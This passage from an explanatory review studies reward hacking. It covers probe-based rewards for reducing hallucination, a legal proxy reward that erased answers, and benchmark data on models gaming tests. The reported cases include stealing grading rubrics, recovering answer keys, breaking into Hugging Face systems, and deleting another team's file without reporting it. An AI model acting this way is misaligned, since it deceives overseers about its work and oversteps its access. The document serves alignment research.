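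Training with the probes as rewards achieved more than using them to select responses. When the untrained model wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim and the probes helped choose one, about 34% of the choices were successful, compared with about 22% using Gemma's own written ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training against those ratings had made the model hallucinate more. The probes therefore extracted information from Gemma's hidden states that its written ratings didn't contain.

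### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that the full procedure reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 held-out questions. The procedure combines the trained model with probes that check for false claims as the model writes. When the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible responses, and the program uses the probes to help choose one and inserts it into the text before the model continues. The paper's detailed results show the fall in the average number of false claims per reply.

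| Stage | False claims per reply | Share of the reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 |
| With corrections and retractions inserted into the text | 9.6 | 35 |
| After discounting claims that the model repaired | 7.4 | 13 |

Training alone therefore accounts for 10 of the 58 points. The largest part comes from what the model writes after an insertion. It makes fewer false claims once its text contains a correction, perhaps because it no longer builds on the first error or because the correction makes it more cautious.

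Much of that effect doesn't require training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own account of the work, reports that the untrained model with probes and insertions already reduced hallucinations by about 31%, mostly through the same effect on later text. The trained model achieved a reduction of about 57% with only one response per flagged claim, so training added roughly 25 points within the full procedure and choosing among 32 responses added very little. Training Gemma to imitate the labelled responses instead produced a 39.4% reduction, based on a single run.

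Without insertions, the trained model made 63.4 claims per reply, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't reduce its errors simply by making fewer claims. But it maintained almost none of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, while the original model maintained between 29% and 44% of them. This happened because maintaining a claim always earned a reward of 0, even if the claim was true, and the reward probes had been trained only on responses to false claims. The problem affected about one true claim per reply, and the 58% figure already includes each of these as an error.

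### The judge and the cost

Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labelled the probes' training data and later scored the final test, using the same instructions for both. The test can still reveal a policy that exploits differences between the probes and Gemini, but it can't reveal mistakes that the probes learned from Gemini, just as a gold model can't reveal errors it shares with a proxy.

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own web searches, but they don't report how often Gemini was wrong. A second judge would have been a stronger check. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), which gave a probe-like signal a small weight alongside an ordinary reward, used two judges for its final hallucination rates. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*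 (2026) scored the same replies with several factuality rewards, which gave results that conflicted with one another and with standard tests, often because the rewards favoured length, format or brevity.

The probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Computing rewards with them cost about $3,818 over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost at least $344,064, about 90 times as much. Their estimate covers only the search fee of $35 per thousand requests, for 32,768 responses per step.

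The comparison leaves out the cost of labeling the probes' training data. At the same price per request, and assuming one request per batch, checking five million claims twice in batches of ten would cost about $35,000. Grading about 660,000 corrections and retractions, at one request each, would add about $23,000. With these costs included, the saving for a single training run is between fivefold and sixfold. It would approach 90-fold only if developers used the same probes for many runs.

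### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can settle the cause.

| | Yeung and Ramaswamy | Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.5 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
| Training | 100 steps of 128 attempts | 360 steps of 32,768 responses |
| Copy that the probe reads | Reloaded regularly from the latest policy | Original model, never updated |
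| Probe | Linear, at one token | Attention across the whole response |
| Labelled examples for the reward probes | About 6,500 attempts at most | About 628,000 responses |
| Other checks in the reward | None | Legibility, format, specificity, limits on the score |
| Final measure | Exact verifier | The judge that labelled the probes' data |

Gradients did not flow through the probe in either experiment, so they can't explain the results. The training program never calculated which change to the hidden states would raise the score. It treated the score of a finished text as a fixed number, as Delta-Belief-RL treats a belief change. Yeung and Ramaswamy write of the policy's "gradient access" to the probe, but they mean only that the score influenced the policy's updates. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites evidence that probes stay largely reliable under this kind of training. However, the arithmetic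 experiment shows that blocking the gradient isn't enough, since the policy can still learn to write text that the probe overrates. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports more generally that training against detectors of dishonesty has sometimes made them less reliable.

**Model size.** A larger model may learn the intended behaviour more easily, which would make it less likely to learn shortcuts. But nobody has repeated either experiment with a model of another size. Yeung and Ramaswamy used their 1.5-billion-parameter model only to test the probe's accuracy and its use in choosing answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, a policy five times as large was no less prone to overoptimisation, which is weak evidence against size as the explanation.

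Goodfire's successful run was longer than the arithmetic run and used about 900 times as many samples. The arithmetic policy was already exploiting its probe by step 40, so early stopping doesn't explain Goodfire's success. Goodfire's run may still have changed its policy less, because its learning rate was a tenth as high and its KL penalty was 20 times as strong. The two papers measure KL divergence on different kinds of text, so comparing their figures wouldn't show which policy changed more.

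If the probe reads an updated copy of the policy, its score can change even when the text doesn't. Ordinary training can cause this drift. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model trained on a coding reward, while the score of a probe refitted to each new version fell only to 0.792. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the original probe became less reliable as models trained with a probe-based penalty, but a refitted probe still scored 0.97 to 0.98.

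Drift probably isn't the main cause of the arithmetic failure. The same copy scores all the attempts at a problem, so a shift that raises every score equally gives none of them an advantage. Run A began with the model whose hidden states the probe was trained on, and it still failed. Run B began with a mismatch between probe and model and failed sooner, so a mismatch may speed up the failure. The exploit was visible in the text as stock phrases, which a frozen copy would also have processed. Scoring the final attempts from both runs with the original model would test the role of drift directly, but Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report doing so.

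After training, Goodfire found that choosing responses with the trained policy's hidden states worked as well as choosing them with the original model's. This suggests that the hidden states had drifted little, though perhaps only because using a frozen copy removed the incentive for drift. Regularly retraining the probe is another possible remedy, but *it is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* warns that this could eventually produce a model whose hidden states no probe can read.

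Differences in the probes and their training data are a more convincing explanation. The arithmetic probe learned from solutions in which style and correctness went together, and it read a single token. Goodfire's correction probe learned from about 490,000 responses, 73% of which were failed corrections. Many of these must have sounded like successful corrections, so the probe had to learn more than how a correction sounds. Probe design may matter too. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that in early tests, as responses grew longer, policies easily evaded simple probes that read the last token or an average, while probes with attention remained effective.

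Goodfire's run had other checks besides the probes. Its policy wrote short responses to specific claims, and the reward ruled out many of the easy ways to score well on a probe, whereas the arithmetic policy could write anything before its answer. Goodfire's policy also took the easiest route to reward early on, making a large number of retractions until another rule made them less rewarding. Prasad and colleagues didn't train a version without these checks, so it is unclear how well their probes alone would have resisted exploitation.

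## When the written check is gamed: tests, format scores and graders

Verifiers and tests, which apply written rules, helped with two of the failures described so far. Multiplying a probe's score by a verifier's score prevented the collapse on arithmetic puzzles, and a model that learned from test results kept improving on programming problems after certainty rewards had stopped helping. But someone has to choose what the rules measure, and an agent can exploit that choice too.

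An early example is a boat-racing agent that OpenAI trained on the game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the developers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. The game counted the points correctly. DeepMind (2020) explains the behaviour as a side effect of reward shaping. Potential-based rewards cancel out over a round trip, but the agent earned full points for these targets on every lap.

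### A legal style without an answer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, studied a similar failure in a language model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on yes-or-no legal questions, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward ignored that line. A program counted three surface features of each reply and combined them:

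reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length.

Each feature is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, with limits at −3 and 3.

Sahoo and Shenk also logged a true reward, not used in training, of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Over about 15,000 replies, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. They then used 320 new questions to compare the model before and after training.

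| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Replies with a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy among those replies | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per reply | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell almost entirely because answers were missing. Among the answers given, accuracy rose, but that result is based on only about 35 replies, and the same measure fell on a smaller set of questions.

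Most of this change doesn't show in the true reward, which stayed roughly flat. Before training, the model gave 160 right answers and 128 wrong ones, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards it gave 23 right and 12 wrong, for an average of 0.03. A model that guesses and a model that never answers get about the same true reward, so an audit that relied on it would have missed the worst of the damage.

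Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal policy under this reward, assuming that a reply can have the same citations, jargon and length with or without an answer. The reward doesn't depend on the answer line, so a long reply can score the same whether or not it includes one, while a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1.

The limit on reply length broke the tie. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, or roughly 193 words, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words. The average reply grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training. The answer came last, so the limit often cut it off.

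Sahoo and Shenk can't tell how much of the collapse comes from a learned preference for not answering and how much comes from truncation. The reward formula suggests that truncation matters more. One standard deviation of length is about 67 words, so replacing a two-word answer with two more words of legal prose adds less than 0.01 to the reward, a very weak direct incentive to drop the answer. Running the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question.

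To measure the gap between the two rewards, Sahoo and Shenk calculated their correlation over a moving window, which ended at −0.02, and a quantity they call the regret gap:

regret gap = rise in proxy reward − α × rise in true reward.

The constant α converts one scale into the other. They estimated it from the first tenth of training, assuming that the two rewards move together at that stage, and the regret gap ended at 1.10. That assumption is doubtful because between steps 15 and 45 of 476, within that first tenth, accuracy on a held-out set fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose. The direction of the gap is clear, but its exact size is unreliable.

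Another measure, meant to flag replies that only look like legal expertise, failed because it depended almost entirely on reply length. Once nearly every reply reached the length limit, almost all of them got the same score.

Sahoo and Shenk propose adding correctness to the reward, with a weight of more than about 2 so that a short correct answer could compete with the long replies. They also suggest asking for the answer first and ending the length reward below the token limit. Unlike the correctness reward, these two changes don't require an answer key. They haven't tested any of the changes, and they ran the experiment only once.

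### What an exact check can leave out

Sahoo and Shenk also checked the model's citations with a program that accepts a case name if each party's name has at least three characters. On 84 held-out questions, the program found 12 case names in the trained model's replies and accepted all of them. One was "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Another was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Some of the others may be real cases whose names the program had shortened.

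The program counted the characters correctly, but a lawyer needs to know whether the case exists. A check can be exact about what it tests and still be only a proxy for what people want. Replacing a learned signal with a written rule removes estimation errors, but not the problems caused by what the rule leaves out.

Rules vary widely in how much they omit. In Countdown, a correct program can fully check whether an expression uses the given numbers and reaches the target. A proof checker can check everything except whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, which a person can check once, before any search for a proof begins.

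A test suite leaves out far more, because it runs a program on a few inputs when the user wants the right output on all of them. Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction e of possible inputs, and the tests are k inputs chosen at random after the program is finished. It passes with probability

(1 − e)ᵏ.

Hidden tests reliably catch very faulty programs but let many slightly faulty ones through. A program that is wrong on half of all inputs passes a set of 20 tests about one time in a million, while one that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes 36% of the time.

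The formula no longer applies if the agent can see the tests. A program that stores the 20 expected outputs always passes, even if it is wrong on every other input. Hiding the tests prevents this only as long as the agent can't find them.

### How current models treat tests

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects recent evidence that models look for hidden tests and answers. Most of this evidence concerns models that have finished training, so "specification gaming" is a more precise term for the behavior than Rogero's "reward hacking".

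In 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the test in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, sometimes by trying to steal the grading rubric. The same year, Anthropic found 18 runs in which the model tried to recover the answer key to a web-research benchmark, and it succeeded in two. The software company Cursor also had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max to repair real software. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful repairs, the model had found a known solution instead of working one out.

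The Cursor result shows that the same tests can be adequate for checking a repair but inadequate for measuring a model's skill, which is what a benchmark is for. A repair copied from the internet may be enough for a user who only wants the bug fixed, but it doesn't show that the model could have written the repair itself.

Gaming can make such measurements almost meaningless. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

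Telling a model not to game a task doesn't reliably help. Rogero reproduces a METR test from 2025 in which a model gamed the task in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", 95% when it asked for only the methods the designer intended, and 70% when it added "Please do not reward hack".

Blocking one route can also lead models to try another. When Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried other commands. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to the test they were taking.

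It isn't clear that more capable models game tests more often. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. A third comparison showed the opposite. There is stronger evidence that their methods have become more sophisticated.

Some of these rates depend on what an AI judge counts as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this by planting exploits in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The count is reliable for the planted exploits, but an agent may also find others.

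### Capability training and reward-seeking

A model that games tests may have learned a particular trick, such as skipping a test that fails, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. In an example from the companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

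Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because both motives then lead to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

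grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second.

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. Describing only the grader's preference didn't work, because models inferred that users shared it.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. The balance between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

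They then tested the model's honesty by requiring it to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The invented documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken: grader rewards finishing | Promise broken: grader rewards honesty |
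|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before it had read any of the documents, so the documents in the first condition didn't teach it to lie. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A model like this would look honest in any test it expected to reward honesty.

Training a model to exploit tests had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, which it learned to pass by editing the test files. The trained model's average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap for a second model, Kimi K2.5, rose from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit them.

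The o3 results come from one training run, and the released model also had safety training. The method has also produced errors. On three of four evaluations, a model deliberately trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model. If they are right about reward-seeking, fixing known exploits one at a time will have a limited effect, because the model will look for gaps in the next check.

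### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also learn from one another how to game a check, without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems that each contained one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code to get past it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

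Most of the detailed results are for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of accepted and rejected code, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

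When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and the work had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled "rejected".

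Vaid offers two explanations, and the results support both. Agents treat the accepted label as permission, which is why changing only the label has such a large effect. The record also contains working code for a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why agents copy rejected cheats. A better reviewer addresses only the first problem. Removing the rejected code from the record would address the second, but Vaid didn't test that.

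To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code had an "accepted" label. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

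Agents carried the habit of cheating over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. In that setting, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

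The models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### The newest models cheat less

Results from December 2026 suggest that this difference extends beyond one experiment. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, includes a reward-hacking benchmark for 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

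| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

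Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the benchmark as counting an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The score is based on how often agents cheat, so a harmless shortcut counts as much as a destructive one.

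The low rates look like a real improvement, though no single test has measured its size. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated in an earlier set of cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its 475 runs. Those tests used different tasks and a different definition of cheating, so the difference between the two sets of rates would be a misleading measure of the improvement.

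Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues saw this when they stated the grader's preference in the prompt. One model sided with users because it had concluded that graders would reward that choice, and GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. A model could therefore have a low cheating rate because it respects the task or because it correctly guesses what will be rewarded, and the two would lead to different behaviour in work that nobody checks.

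## What has been proved about proxies, world models and beliefs

A benchmark can catch only the exploits its scenarios make possible, but a proof could in principle cover every policy that training might produce, including ones nobody has thought of. Researchers have looked for such proofs for proxy rewards, agents' learned world models, and rewards based on beliefs. Most of the results are negative, but they show what a designer would need to know to optimise safely.

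### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Let J(π) be the average total reward under policy π. Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. The two rewards may be equivalent, meaning they rank all policies the same way, or one may be trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score. Designers would like a proxy between these two cases, one that is simpler than the true reward but never contradicts it.

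In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom looks safe, because the one room it leaves out is never worth more to the owner than a room it rewards.

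That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy reward is 0.9 and the true reward is 1.9. If it instead always cleans only the attic, both rewards are 1, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two are equivalent or one is trivial. The proof relies on the fact that total reward is linear in visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

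J(π) = sum over states s and actions a of R(s, a) × visits(s, a).

Each reward therefore corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of visit counts. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in visit counts raises one reward and lowers the other. For the robot, cleaning the attic one percentage point more often and the kitchen two points less often raises the proxy by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.01.

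The theorem's key assumption is that the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It also applies to policies within a KL limit around a starting policy that gives every action some probability, because the limit permits every small enough change to that policy. A tight limit can keep the harm small, but the two rewards will still rank some policies within it differently.

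### What a smaller set of policies changes

If the set of policies is finite, such as all the deterministic policies in a small environment, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually turn the true reward into its negative. Every preference between two policies must pass through a tie before it reverses. The reward at the first tie treats some policies as equal but contradicts none of the original preferences.

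*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the original theorem. If the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line, the first tie makes every policy tie, and the proxy is trivial. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can match the true preference between them, reverse it or rank them equally, and none of these is a useful simplification.

A designer can know that a safe proxy exists without knowing which one it is. If the owner values the three rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding the robot equally for each room is safe as long as the robot doesn't randomise. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy gives more reward for the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for the kitchen alone. To choose a safe proxy, the designer would need to know the true values fairly precisely, and would then have less need for a proxy.

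A language model assigns probabilities to replies, so its possible policies form an infinite set. But a real network can't produce every combination of probabilities, so this set may not contain an open set. For infinite sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a useful unhackable proxy exists and one where their attempt to build one fails. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly settle the case of real networks. They still judge learned rewards "almost certainly hackable", and recommend using them to produce a policy in a controlled setting and then validating that policy before deployment.

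### Learned models of the world

Some agents plan with a world model, a network that predicts the results of their actions. Even if the reward is correct, such an agent may find a plan that works only in the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the definition of hackability to this case. It keeps the reward fixed and compares the real transition probabilities with the model's. The pair is exploitable if some policy has a higher expected return than another under the model's probabilities but a lower one under the real probabilities.

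The main theorem has the same form as the one for rewards. If the set of policies contains an open set, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless the two are equivalent or one is trivial.

The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because total reward isn't linear in the transition probabilities. An error at one step changes which states the agent reaches at every later step. The new proof uses the fact that total reward varies smoothly with the policy. At each policy, it compares the directions in which total reward rises fastest under the model and in reality. If those directions differ at any policy, a small change to that policy raises one total and lowers the other. Otherwise, both totals must rank all policies the same way. The same argument works for two reward functions, so it also proves the earlier theorem.

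The parallel does not extend to finite sets of policies, where no general guarantee of a useful safe model exists. The counterexample has two states, each with one right action. One policy is always right, one is always wrong, and one is right in only one of the states. The third policy ranks between the other two whatever the transition probabilities are. All models are therefore equivalent, so no model can be safe without being equivalent. This rules out a general guarantee but doesn't demonstrate a danger, since an agent would rank these three policies correctly under any model. The general conditions under which finite sets of policies have useful safe models are still unknown.

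Any exploitable pair of world models can be converted into a hackable pair of rewards, but the converse does not always hold. For example, if rewards depend only on the action and the policies ignore the state, errors in predicting the next state cannot affect the ranking of the policies.

### How far ahead an imperfect model can plan

A strict definition counts even a tiny disagreement as exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance, ε, and counts a reversal only if one policy is better by more than ε in the model and the other is better by more than ε in reality.

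In one example, a machine earns a reward of 1 per step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. Lever A is harmless, and lever B breaks the machine with a small probability δ per pull. The agent's learned model swaps the two levers, so the agent always pulls B. With discount factor γ, the effective planning horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Always pulling A is worth h, and always pulling B is worth h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

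| Effective horizon | Error per step (δ) | Value of pulling A | Value of pulling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 50.3 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 100 | 99.0 |

An error of one percentage point costs 8% of the reward over ten steps and about half of it over a hundred. This example is the worst case. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that no reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon is at most

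H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1, a model error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.01% allows 101, so cutting the error by a factor of 100 lets the agent plan about nine times as far ahead.

Here δ is the largest error over all states and actions, where error is the total probability the model puts in the wrong place. A network can have a very low average error and still be badly wrong about a state it rarely saw in training. The formula then gives a short horizon, but a designer who used the average error instead would wrongly conclude that the horizon is long.

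### How often training finds the exploit

Both theorems prove only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that a policy with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward makes a pair hackable but is rarely a concern. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change, and the proxy does no harm by failing to reward one.

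They reply that nobody can reliably predict the path that deep reinforcement learning takes through the space of policies. Improvements in training can suddenly change behaviour, so a guarantee that depends on the agent missing an exploit may not last. They also cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built proxy rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

Both points seem right. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a proxy is safe regardless of what training does, but they don't give the probability of failure. To estimate that, we need experiments like those that measured overoptimisation in language models.

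In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often optimising a proxy too hard lowers the true reward in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew pairs of random rewards, took one as the true reward, and made proxies by blending in the other in varying proportions. As they optimised the proxies harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Almost all of these pairs would count as hackable over stochastic policies, so hackability alone is a poor predictor of a decline. The 19.3% includes declines of any size, and real designers don't choose their proxies at random, so the figure is little help in estimating how often a particular reward model will fail.

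### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues also explain the decline geometrically. They represent each policy by its visit counts, or state-action occupancy. The possible occupancies form a polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward is an arrow through this solid, and the angle between the true and proxy arrows measures how much the rewards differ.

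With a single choice among three replies, the solid is a triangle. Suppose replies A, B and C have true qualities of 1, 0 and 0.5 and proxy rewards of 0.9, 0 and 1. Adding the same constant to all three values of either measure doesn't change which replies it favors, so we subtract each measure's average before calculating the angle between them, which is about 35°.

Training starts with equal probabilities and moves in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest.

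| Stage | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| B reaches zero | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Inside the triangle, the policy can move straight along the proxy arrow. This arrow is less than 90° from the true arrow, so true quality rises too. Once B's probability reaches zero, the policy can raise the proxy only by shifting probability from A to C, which lowers true quality.

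Larger problems have many boundaries. Each time the policy reaches one, it has to turn in a new direction, which may reduce the true reward. The proxy also rises more slowly after each turn, because the path points further away from the proxy arrow. Declines in true reward therefore become more likely as optimisation continues, but they are less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

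### Stopping before the decline

This picture leads to a stopping rule. The designer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy arrow,

where distance means distance between occupancies. Below this threshold, at least one possible true reward within the angle θ would fall if training continued.

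In the three-reply example, the proxy arrow has length 0.78, and the threshold is 0.45 when θ = 35°. The proxy gains 0.78 per unit of distance on the first stretch but only 0.07 on the second, which is below the threshold, so training stops exactly at the peak.

The rule would stop training at the same point if A's true quality were 0.5 and C's were 1. The angle between the proxy and the true reward would then be smaller, about 25°, and further training would raise quality from 0.76 to 1. To let training continue, the designer would have to know that the angle was no more than about 5°. A designer who wrongly assumed 5° in the original example would let training run to the end, and quality would fall back to 0.50.

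In the simulations, the rule prevented every decline, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline matters more than performance. Calculating occupancies also takes a lot of computation in large environments. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, so the rule still needs a reference signal.

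Commenting on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post introducing the paper, John Wentworth objected that the theory assumes a proxy that is approximately right, whereas the usual problem is a proxy that fails completely in some new situation. A co-author of the paper replied that the angle between two rewards gives every state and action equal weight, so it can be large even when the rewards look close on ordinary behaviour.

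The difference can be large, as in Gans's example with three outputs. The correlation between proxy reward and true quality was 0.88 under the starting policy, because that policy rarely produced the odd output C. When all three outputs count equally, the angle between the two rewards is exactly 90°.

In the same example, the change in quality depends on the path optimization takes. Moving straight along the proxy arrow would leave mean quality at 0.743 until B's probability reached zero, and quality would then fall. With a KL penalty, quality first rose to 0.862 because C started with little probability. Another commenter on the blog post doubted that language-model training resembles direct ascent through the space of occupancies, and the example supports that doubt. The geometry explains how quality can decline, but it doesn't show where quality would peak for a language model.

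### Judging plans by the current reward function

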